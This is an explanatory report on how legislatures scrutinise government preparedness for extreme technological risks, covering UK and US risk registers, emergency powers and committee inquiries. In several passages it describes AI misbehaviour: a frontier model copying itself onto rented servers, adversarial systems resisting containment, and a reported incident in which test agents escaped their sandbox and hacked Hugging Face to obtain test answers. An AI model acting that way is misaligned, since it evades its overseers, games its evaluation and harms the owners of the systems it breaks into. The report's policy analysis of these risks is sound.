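# How legislatures examine preparedness for extreme technological risk

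## Extreme technological risk and the powers of a legislature

An extreme technological risk is a possible event that technology could cause or enable. It is unlikely in any one year but could kill very many people or disable a society. Governments do most of the planning for such events. Their ministers, civil servants and emergency agencies assess the danger, write the plans and would run the response. National legislatures check that work by asking what the government expects to happen, what it has bought and rehearsed, and who would be in charge during the event. Extreme technological risks are harder to examine than floods or storms, partly because of the nature of the risks and partly because of politics.

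### The risks

Researchers at the University of Cambridge were using the term "extreme technological risk" by 2015, when a three-year project on it began. *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, an account of the project by its funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, describes the concern that new technologies could give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm or, in the case of artificial intelligence, remove that power from human control altogether. *Managing extreme technological risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge centre that ran the project, lists engineered pandemics and advanced AI alongside nuclear war and climate change.

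A related term, global catastrophic risk, means a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, including risks to human survival. The US Congress wrote a version of it into law in 2022. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The two terms overlap only partly. A supervolcano is a global catastrophic risk but not a technological one. An attack that cut off one country's electricity for months would be an extreme technological risk even if the rest of the world functioned normally.

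One example of extreme technological risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) copies itself onto rented cloud servers before its developer has released it.

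An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that someone has altered or built to spread more easily or to kill more of the people it infects. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* raised the possibility of bioweapons more dangerous than any disease humanity has faced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

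In an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, people use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs power, water or payment systems. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from this ability.

### Why floods are a poor guide

Flood planners can use decades of river levels to estimate how often water will reach the top of a flood wall. Nobody has a comparable record for escaped AI models or engineered viruses. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

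Unlike storms, attackers look for weaknesses in defences, and some AI systems might too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides loss of control into accidental cases, which stop once someone breaks the link between the systems involved, and adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. Automatic cut-offs, like the halts that stop trading in a falling stock market, suit accidental cases. Adversarial cases call for escalating steps, and responders have to make sure that the system has left no dormant copies before they reconnect anything.

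A pathogen can cross borders with its hosts, and an AI system can run on servers in several countries at once, so a national plan may depend on powers that the nation does not have.

The last difference is that a state usually has its own weather forecasters, while a few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. In September 2026, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported that the US developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models and advises ministers on their risks. If that is right, ministers would have had little independent information about the model to give Parliament, however hard Parliament pressed them.

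### Preparedness and the stages of risk management

Preparedness means the plans, powers, people, stocks and practice that exist before an emergency so that a state can detect, contain and survive it. Prevention lowers the chance of an emergency. Regulation means binding rules on companies and people. Most regulation aims at prevention, but rules can also serve preparedness, for instance by requiring developers to tell the state quickly when something goes wrong. Resilience is a society's ability to keep essential services going through a shock and recover afterwards.

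The paper *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats readiness for a serious incident separately from measures that make one less likely. It cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggesting that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years.

Outsiders such as legislators can examine preparedness for an event without settling how likely it is. Suppose the model that copies itself onto rented servers did so today. A committee can find out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to make a cloud company shut the servers down. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such questions are tractable across a wide range of futures, whereas ranking the risks accurately is not.

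Gruetzemacher separates scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan helps only where control can still be regained. Where it cannot, all the useful work comes earlier, in building infrastructure so that a system cannot get into that position. A legislature that looked only at response plans would miss that work. On a more everyday scale, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that incident response matters particularly where prevention is difficult, and that it is hard to prepare for incidents nobody has foreseen.

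Risk management has five stages: assess, prevent, prepare, respond and recover. The table takes an engineered pathogen as its case.

| Stage | What it involves | The legislature's part |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Scientists and officials judge how an outbreak could start and how bad it could get | Asks for the assessment and questions its assumptions |
| Prevent | Laboratories secure dangerous samples; DNA suppliers screen orders | Decides which precautions the law should compel |
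| Prepare | Health services build stocks, train staff and rehearse | Votes the money and examines whether the plans would work |
| Respond | The government traces cases, limits contact and distributes treatment | Has passed the emergency powers beforehand; questions ministers on their use |
| Recover | Services reopen and officials revise the plans | Pays for rebuilding and inquires into what went wrong |

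Legislators have little to do hour by hour during the response. They should find out beforehand whether emergency powers are missing or stocks are too small.

### What a legislature can do

A legislature can make law, vote money, question ministers, hold inquiries and require reports.

Lawmaking is the strongest of these powers because it binds people outside government as well as inside it. California and New York have used it to obtain information held by private companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how both states passed laws requiring major AI developers to disclose their approach to safety and report incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, requires developers to report safety incidents within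 72 hours.

Funding matters because most of the cost of preparedness falls in years without a disaster. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress authorised the running costs of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to rise by 10 per cent a year for three years, according to the text of the law on govinfo. In the United States, an authorisation only permits spending. Congress must supply the money in a separate appropriation, and it may supply less than it authorised.

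Questions are a quicker way to examine preparedness. In Britain and countries with similar systems, ministers sit in the legislature and answer there in person, while in the United States, officials testify at committee hearings. According to LBC, when the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep the country safer. It is useful to have that answer on the record, but a few minutes in a full chamber leave little time to ask which official would do what.

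A committee inquiry gives a legislature time to examine preparedness in detail. The committee picks a subject, collects written evidence, questions witnesses over weeks or months and publishes its findings. The Cambridge paper *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* records some of the questions that a British committee on risk assessment and risk planning put to its witnesses. The committee asked what they understood "extreme risk" to mean, which risks the country was poorly prepared for, and how effectively departments mitigated them.

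Finally, a legislature can require the government to report. Under the 2022 Act, the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. A report was due to four congressional committees within a year, and another is due every ten years after that. The Secretary must consult outside experts, including experts on emerging technologies (FindLaw, *6 U.S.C. § 823*). RAND (2024), a research organisation, carried out the analysis for the department and covered six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics of natural or synthetic origin, and supervolcanoes. The ten-year interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI.

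Permanent and temporary committees do most of the work of examining preparedness, but they can usually only make recommendations. A committee may be able to summon a witness, but it cannot order a ministry to buy vaccines or rewrite a plan. The full legislature can do that by passing a law or attaching conditions to funding, though a government with a majority can usually block it. A committee's influence therefore depends on the evidence it makes public and on whether anyone later checks what happened to its recommendations.

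### Too little attention, or the wrong kind

A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any one year has about a 40 per cent chance of happening over fifty years, which would justify a good deal of spending. Over a five-year term of office, the chance is about 5 per cent. A minister who pays for a stockpile takes money from something voters can see to prepare for a disaster that is unlikely to happen before the term ends.

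Successful precautions also earn little credit, because nothing happens and a stockpile that expires unused looks like waste. The people with most to lose may not be voters, since, as CSER observes, future generations have no voice in present politics. These arguments from incentives predict a pattern more than they prove one, but the history of the 2022 Act fits it. *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists' case for the bill that preceded the Act, complained that pandemics and climate change had already caught the US government unprepared.

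Divided responsibility makes things worse. According to govinfo, the 2022 Act names sixteen groups of officials who must contribute to the assessment, including the President's national security adviser, the director of the FBI and the heads of NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Each is responsible for part of the problem and can reasonably assume that someone else will pay for the rest.

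Other people worry instead that vivid but speculative dangers will crowd out ordinary ones. Part of their objection is that estimates of expected harm can rest on guesses. Planners who multiply probability by harm will count a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people as 8,000 expected deaths. If they raise the guess to one in 100,000, the figure becomes 80,000, even though no observation has changed. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, objects to using this kind of expected-value reasoning under uncertainty and to simplistic models built around single threats. It also argues that the field's dominant approach does not represent most people's values. Some people also suspect companies' motives. In September 2026 the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones, who himself wanted a treaty on superintelligence, described a debate that ranged from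 talk of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" by companies about to sell shares, LBC reported.

Vivid threats have distorted planning before. FEMA once used 15 national scenarios to work out what capabilities the United States needed. Twelve of them concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the resulting list at the expense of other threats. They also warn that governments tend to react to whichever risk is currently salient, which would mean years of neglect followed by a rush. They recommend looking first for capabilities that help in many scenarios. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other states ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, though the ranking is only illustrative because the team had rated just 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Such capabilities would presumably help in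 ordinary emergencies too, which weakens the crowding-out objection to them, but not to a stockpile against one particular pathogen.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human oversight, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on these agents to measure their hacking ability. They escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were after the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot". After an earlier alert, on 27 June, on-call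 staff had decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). People regained control, so the episode was not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but their judgement that AI systems posed no immediate risk of that kind rests on evidence from before December 2025. In August, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, which OpenAI had requested and limited to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. In November, 26 members of the US House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety.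 Its announcement, quoted in Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), cited the breach as a reason for Congress to act.

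## How governments plan for emergencies, and where extreme technological risks fall

Britain divides emergency planning among the Cabinet Office, other government departments and local responders, while the United States divides it among the White House, FEMA and the states. No single body in either country assesses, plans for and responds to every risk, so a committee needs to know which body to ask about each task.

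### The United Kingdom

British planning starts with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document covering the most serious risks to the country. Each risk's owner, normally a government department, estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. Panels of specialists, each with an independent chair, then challenge the estimates. According to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, officials now update the NSRA on a rolling basis. They are also reviewing its method, partly so that it can cover several scenarios for one risk, and will apply the results from 2027.

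Most risks currently have one main scenario, the reasonable worst case, which is a severe but plausible version of the event. Planners use it to score the risk and decide how much capacity they need. For river flooding, it is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

The National Risk Register is the public version of the NSRA. The newest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. The accompanying guide, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), counts 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, and acknowledges that the register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. In the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials also grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score, so readers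 cannot tell how bad the worst risk in a group is.

A register shows how bad an emergency could be, but not whether the country could cope. For that, officials keep a National Capabilities Assessment, which compares the government's readiness in 23 areas of response with what the worst-case scenarios would require. In 2026 they set up a team to challenge its findings for the first time. The assessment is an internal document, although it comes closer than the register to what a committee on preparedness would want to know.

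In the UK, one department leads on each risk, from planning through to recovery, usually the one that deals with the subject day to day. In July 2026 the security minister, Angela Eagle, defended this arrangement to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, arguing that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said a separate national agency would have to prepare for everything without that specialist knowledge. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, the Cabinet Office has shared responsibility for catastrophes that spread across many sectors.

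Coordination between departments is the weak point. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) coordinates planning for severe space weather, which can damage power grids and satellites. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) that the centre of government did not fully understand how different sectors planned to respond, and that officials had run few exercises to test the plans. Space weather is a familiar hazard with a named department in charge, so a committee might expect larger gaps where the hazard is new and it is unclear which department leads.

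The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets out legal duties and emergency powers. Its first part requires "category 1" responders, including councils, emergency services and health bodies, to assess risks, keep plans and warn the public. Utilities and transport operators are in category 2 and have lighter duties to cooperate and share information. AI developers and cloud companies are in neither category.

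The second part of the Act lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead of this power.

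As worded, the power could probably be used on a British cloud company whose servers were running an escaped AI model. Ministers would have to show that an emergency had begun or was about to begin, and that existing law might not be enough. No one has used the power this way, and an order would not bind a company whose servers were abroad. The Cabinet Office has asked for views on the Act before its next five-yearly review, so a committee could ask now whether the power covers such a case.

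Local resilience forums bring together the responders in each area. England has 38 and Wales has four, with equivalents in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Each writes a risk register for its area. Lincolnshire's priorities include surges from the North Sea, while Wiltshire and Swindon's include safety at high-security research sites. In the guide's table of sample priorities for England, Gloucestershire and Nottinghamshire list cyber security or cyber resilience, and no forum lists AI.

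A forum has no legal powers, so its members act under their own. Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, told the National Resilience Committee that if forums became separate statutory bodies, their members would pass their responsibilities on to the forums. Eagle gave an example of local responders knowing something ministers did not. During the pandemic, central government told the Wirral, in north-west England, that 8,000 or 9,000 residents would need to shield at home. She said the real number was three or four times as high.

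In a national emergency, UK ministers and officials meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Its membership changes with the emergency. The COBR Directorate, formed in 2025, supports it and also runs the government's longer-term resilience work. In the year to June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office, the government's crisis structures dealt with heatwaves, three winter storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak, a hantavirus outbreak on a ship and the effects of war in the Middle East. Officials are updating the "War Books", the classified plans for a national conflict, for the first time since 2004, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*.

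The list for that year contains no AI emergency, but one involving AI followed in November, when a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the Prime Minister told MPs the speed of the activity suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Officials took services offline as a precaution, and payments continued. By that account, the existing arrangements coped with AI as a tool in a familiar kind of attack. The episode is little guide to how they would cope with an AI system that was itself resisting containment.

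### The United States

In the United States, a state's governor leads the response to most disasters, and the federal government helps when the state cannot manage. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates that help. Between disasters, it awards preparedness grants and sets planning standards.

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the executive to maintain a National Preparedness Goal. The 2015 edition lists 32 "core capabilities" of a prepared country, grouped under prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Mass care, for instance, means feeding and sheltering people who have lost their homes, whether to a hurricane or a bomb. States set targets for what they would need in their own worst scenarios, compare these with what they have, and report the gaps to FEMA.

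A capability list can therefore help with threats that no one has foreseen, and planners have built a method on this idea. But a list can also omit needed capabilities. The 2015 list, for example, includes cybersecurity but not the ability to find and shut down every copy of an AI system across many companies' servers.

The federal government has also assessed risks centrally. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft that includes material from a 2011 assessment, was meant to guide the development of civilian capabilities. Experts from several agencies estimated how often cyber events affecting data would happen. Their estimates, which the agencies had not formally vetted, went into a classified technical report. An executive order of March 2025 told the President's national security adviser to coordinate a new National Risk Register for infrastructure, and moved more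 of the responsibility for preparedness to states and localities. Separately, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires an assessment of the very largest risks.

Presidential disaster declarations release most federal help. Under the Stafford Act of 1988, a governor normally requests a declaration on the ground that the disaster is more than the state and its local governments can handle. FEMA assesses the damage and advises the President, who can declare an emergency or a major disaster. A major disaster declaration releases more money, including long-term aid for rebuilding, but the Act defines major disasters more narrowly than emergencies, as natural catastrophes or, whatever their cause, fires, floods and explosions.

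An AI-enabled attack that cut off a region's electricity without causing a fire would fit the definition of an emergency more easily than the narrower definition of a major disaster. But the narrower definition has proved flexible. In 2020 President Trump declared major disasters in every state because of Covid-19, although the Act does not mention pandemics.

A declaration supplies money, staff and equipment, but it does not settle who should direct the technical response to a cyber attack on private companies. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, examines the attacks on the software supplier SolarWinds, the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the payment processor Change Healthcare. It finds that the main failures were in governance, whereas most earlier writing had focused on technical weaknesses. If an AI model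 escaped, governments would also have to decide who is in charge, probably with less time to do so.

The table sets these bodies beside a parliamentary committee.

| Body | Purpose | Time horizon | Access to secrets | Power to act | Independence from ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBR Directorate, UK | Coordinates planning and crisis response | Two to five years for scored risks; hours in a crisis | Sees the full NSRA | Coordinates departments, which hold most of the powers | None; its staff are civil servants |
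| Lead department, UK | Plans for its own risks and leads the response | Mostly the same | Sees what concerns its own risks | Has budgets, staff and legal powers in its field | None; a minister heads it |
| Local resilience forum, UK | Coordinates local responders | Years for planning; hours in an emergency | Uses the NSRA | Members act under their own powers | Partial; many members answer to local bodies |
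| COBR, UK | Takes decisions in a national emergency | Hours to months | Can see intelligence | Directs the government's response | None; ministers usually chair it |
| FEMA, US | Supports states before and after disasters | Days for response; years for planning and rebuilding | Can see classified federal assessments | Gives grants and, after a declaration, aid | None; its head serves under the President |
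| Parliamentary committee | Checks the planning and reports in public | Whatever its terms of reference allow | Depends largely on what ministers will share | Recommends | High, though the governing party may hold most seats |

A committee can look further ahead than any of the British bodies. It can ask about the next thirty years, while officials score a risk over five years at most.

### How a register scores a risk

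The owner of a risk estimates the chance that the reasonable worst case will happen at least once during a set period. The period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism or cyber attacks, because those threats change quickly, and five years for everything else. The owner then scores the harm from 0 to 5 in each of seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. Officials combine these scores into one. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* shows that officials were already doing this for the 2023 register.

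| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The likelihood bands are from 2026, and the bands for deaths are from the 2025 register. The bands for deaths have probably not changed, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives 200 deaths as the upper limit for a "moderate" impact (a score of 3) in the new edition.

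Officials plot the two scores on a grid, with likelihood along one side and impact up the other. Each step up the scale represents roughly a fivefold increase, so a local accident and a national disaster can fit on one chart. But the top band for deaths has no upper limit, and the bottom band for likelihood goes down almost to zero. Many extreme technological risks belong in the corner where those two bands meet.

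In an example with invented numbers, risk A would kill 1,500 people and has a 4 per cent chance of happening over the period, while risk B would kill 1,000,000 people and has a 0.1 per cent chance. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 60 expected deaths for A and 1,000 for B. If both risks fall in the top impact band, both score 5 for impact. A scores 3 for likelihood and B scores 1, so the matrix ranks A higher, although B has almost 17 times as many expected deaths.

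The example does not prove that planners should rank risks by expected deaths. One objection to expected-value reasoning is that a figure like 0.1 per cent may be little more than a guess. But here the guess would have to be about 17 times too high before A had more expected deaths than B. A committee could ask officials for the estimated number of deaths behind every score of 5, which they could supply without claiming to know the likelihood any better than they do.

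The two assessment periods can also make likelihood scores misleading. A 5 per cent chance over five years is about 1 per cent a year, while a 5 per cent chance over two years is about 2.5 per cent a year. An accident and an attack with the same score may therefore differ considerably in how often planners expect them.

Officials estimate the likelihood of an accident or natural hazard from data, models and expert analysis. They judge the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intentions and capabilities and the targets' vulnerability. Loss of control over an AI system fits neither approach well, because there is no long record to model and it could happen without any hostile state or terrorist group intending it.

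Planning for the wrong scenario can do more damage than misjudging how serious a risk is. Before Covid-19, British planners ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but they had influenza in mind. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a Lords inquiry into risk planning, told the House in January 2023 that officials had said a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By then, he said, about 211,000 people had died. His speech is on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary proceedings.

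The outcome was more than 2,000 times the estimate but only two points higher on the scale above, where 100 deaths would score 3 and 211,000 would score 5. The UK government later explained that planners had expected an influenza plan to overlap considerably with a plan for other airborne diseases. Its current pandemic scenario allows for an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, and planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread.

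A committee could ask a similar question about water in the 2026 register. After further analysis, officials raised the failure of water infrastructure to the top impact score, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, they rated a cyber attack on water infrastructure only "moderate". This may be partly because the attack scenario involves one water company. Planners might still need to consider an attacker who used AI to break into several companies at once.

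### Where AI stands

The register covers some extreme technological risks, though often under another name. An engineered pathogen could come under the pandemic entry or under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could come under one of the cyber attack entries. The closest entry for loss of control is the chronic risk from AI in general.

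The UK government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that requires a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The main risk register scores only acute risks. The government covers chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. That document puts AI under technology and cyber security, alongside the growing reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

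Between January and March 2026, members of Parliament asked in written questions whether the government had defined a level of AI capability, including the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that would trigger action. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied on 14 January in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed those risks between them, including defining thresholds. DSIT did not set thresholds in areas that belonged to other departments. Narayan did not say whether any of the four departments had set one.

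Narayan was also asked that day whether ministers could delay or ban a model's release if AISI judged that it posed a serious risk of helping people make such weapons. He pointed to existing laws for particular sectors and gave the example of the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. That would stop a ministry from buying the model, but the developer could still release it to everyone else. He named no power to prevent a release.

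In February, a member asked whether the next register would include scenarios for loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied on 25 February that officials kept all the risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that DSIT kept a separate AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios. This is useful to know because it means that officials have at least described such events. When the new national register appeared in July, its guide still listed AI as a chronic risk and named no loss-of-control scenario among the additions.

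The least direct answer came on 5 March, after a member asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness across government for loss of control. Narayan described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. These are worthwhile research programmes, but he did not name a committee, a plan or an official responsible for coordinating the departments. Such an arrangement may have existed, and part of it could have been secret, but a minister could have named a lead department without revealing anything sensitive.

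The government went further on 12 October, when Narayan announced work to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. His post had by then risen to Cabinet level, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Jarvis, the security minister, would lead a programme across departments to strengthen cyber defences, and officials would examine how to report near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

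In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement created no new regulatory powers, set no timetable and placed no obligations on AI developers. In November the Prime Minister announced a Cabinet committee on AI. He also read MPs a letter in which AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

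### Chronic or acute?

Planners treat AI as a chronic risk partly because it affects jobs, public trust, crime and defence over many years, and a single score for likelihood and impact would be a poor measure of any of these effects. The UK government argues that chronic risks mostly call for changes in strategy and policy, while an acute risk may need an emergency response. It uses different methods for chronic risks, drawing on studies of possible futures and of how systems affect one another.

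Planners also prepare for consequences that many risks share. A hospital that loses power needs a generator whether a storm or an AI-enabled attack caused the outage. The departments responsible for acute risks must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could make the acute ones worse. Adding an entry for every possible use of AI might only repeat the same power cuts and cyber attacks. A vivid scenario can also narrow planners' thinking, as the influenza scenario did before 2020.

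Since AI first appeared in the register in 2023, critics have pressed for it to be classed as an acute risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that the 2023 edition left AI out of its acute risks, even though the register recognised that AI had both chronic and acute effects. The Centre gave accidents, cyber attacks and false information as examples of sudden harm. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers did not know what to do about it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). Three years later Jones, by then a minister, presented Parliament with a register that still classed AI as a chronic risk.

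The critics have a strong case about the definition. A model's escape onto rented servers would be a discrete event, and responders would have hours or days to act. The breach at Hugging Face also had a beginning and an end, and responders to a larger one might need the state's help.

Planners can classify a subject as a chronic risk and still list specific events within it as acute risks. Climate change is a chronic risk, while floods and heatwaves are acute risks with their own scenarios. The gradual change in cyber threats is on the chronic list, and cyber attacks on particular services are in the main register. Similarly, AI could stay on the chronic list, and loss of control could have its own acute entry.

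The argument from shared consequences is harder to answer, but it covers only part of the problem. Generators, hospital beds and emergency broadcasts would help after many kinds of AI incident, but not with finding and shutting off an escaped model. That task requires separate legal powers, technical staff and contacts abroad. If officials measure readiness only against acute scenarios that do not involve an escape, they may never discover that they lack this capability.

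The likelihood of such an event would remain very uncertain. The UK government already gives its scores a confidence rating and draws lines on its charts to show uncertainty, and it could do the same here. The review of the NSRA's method could also let planners use several loss-of-control scenarios, starting with those DSIT already has, which would reduce the danger of preparing for just one. Ministers would also have to decide whether an acute entry should be owned by DSIT, which knows most about the technology, or the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the response when an emergency spreads across departments.

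## Kinds of parliamentary body that can do this work

If an AI model escaped, several British departments would be involved in the response, but most parliamentary committees oversee only one department. A legislature that wants to examine the whole response can broaden an existing committee's work, create a new committee or give the work to outsiders. Its choice affects how soon the work can start and whether anyone will still be there in two years to ask what the government did about the findings.

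### Temporary inquiry committees

A chamber sets up a temporary committee by passing a motion that names the subject and usually a deadline. Its members are sitting legislators, chosen roughly in proportion to party strength and supported by a few clerks and specialist advisers. In British-style parliaments, the committee can usually call for witnesses and documents as a permanent committee can. The House of Lords' National Resilience Committee, for example, reported in November 2026 after a nine-month inquiry, according to Elbalad News' *تقرير برلماني بريطاني يحذر*.

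Members of a temporary committee can concentrate on one subject, which helps when the subject is as technical as engineered pathogens. But the committee often disbands before the government replies, so no one is specifically responsible for following up.

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, set up a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, with members from both houses. According to the broadcaster RTÉ, the committee held hearings with people from many parts of Irish society between June and November. It published its first interim report, with 85 recommendations, on 16 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*). One recommendation was to make the committee permanent.

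The committee's main demand was for an immediate, coordinated approach across government, led by a national AI Office due to open by August 2026. This bears on catastrophic risk only indirectly. In an emergency, the office would at least give a company one place to report that its model had escaped, but an office set up to coordinate policy might lack both the staff and the powers to shut the model down.

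In June 2026 the committee made 39 more recommendations, mostly about keeping the AI Office independent of any government department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). The Irish Times' *Europe at ‘critical moment’ to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the committee's new chair, Naoise Ó Cearúil, has since called for an international agreement on AI and compared it to past treaties on nuclear energy. His call is closer to extreme risk, but he was speaking for himself at a conference on copyright.

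When the government prepared the main Irish bill to regulate AI, the joint committee that deals with enterprise led the early scrutiny, rather than the committee that had spent a year on AI. The enterprise committee had not yet published its report when the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) came out in July.

### Permanent departmental committees

The House of Commons appoints a committee to follow each main government department. One of these, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has eleven MPs, seven from the governing Labour Party, and a small permanent staff. Under the standing orders of the House, it can send for people, papers and records. Its remit covers the spending, administration and policy of one department and its associated public bodies.

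A permanent committee can start quickly because it already has members, staff and powers. On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind followed, and then AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks later.

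The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. For instance, the state has no legal right to access AI models, developers do not have to report incidents, and no one has the power to halt unsafe development. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator separate from AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

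Compulsory reporting and a power to halt development would help in an emergency. But all ten gaps concern the rules for AI companies, and none concerns whether the government could detect an escaped model itself or who would run the response. A committee that scrutinises a business department will naturally look first at how the state regulates business. A different committee scrutinises the Cabinet Office, which would coordinate the response.

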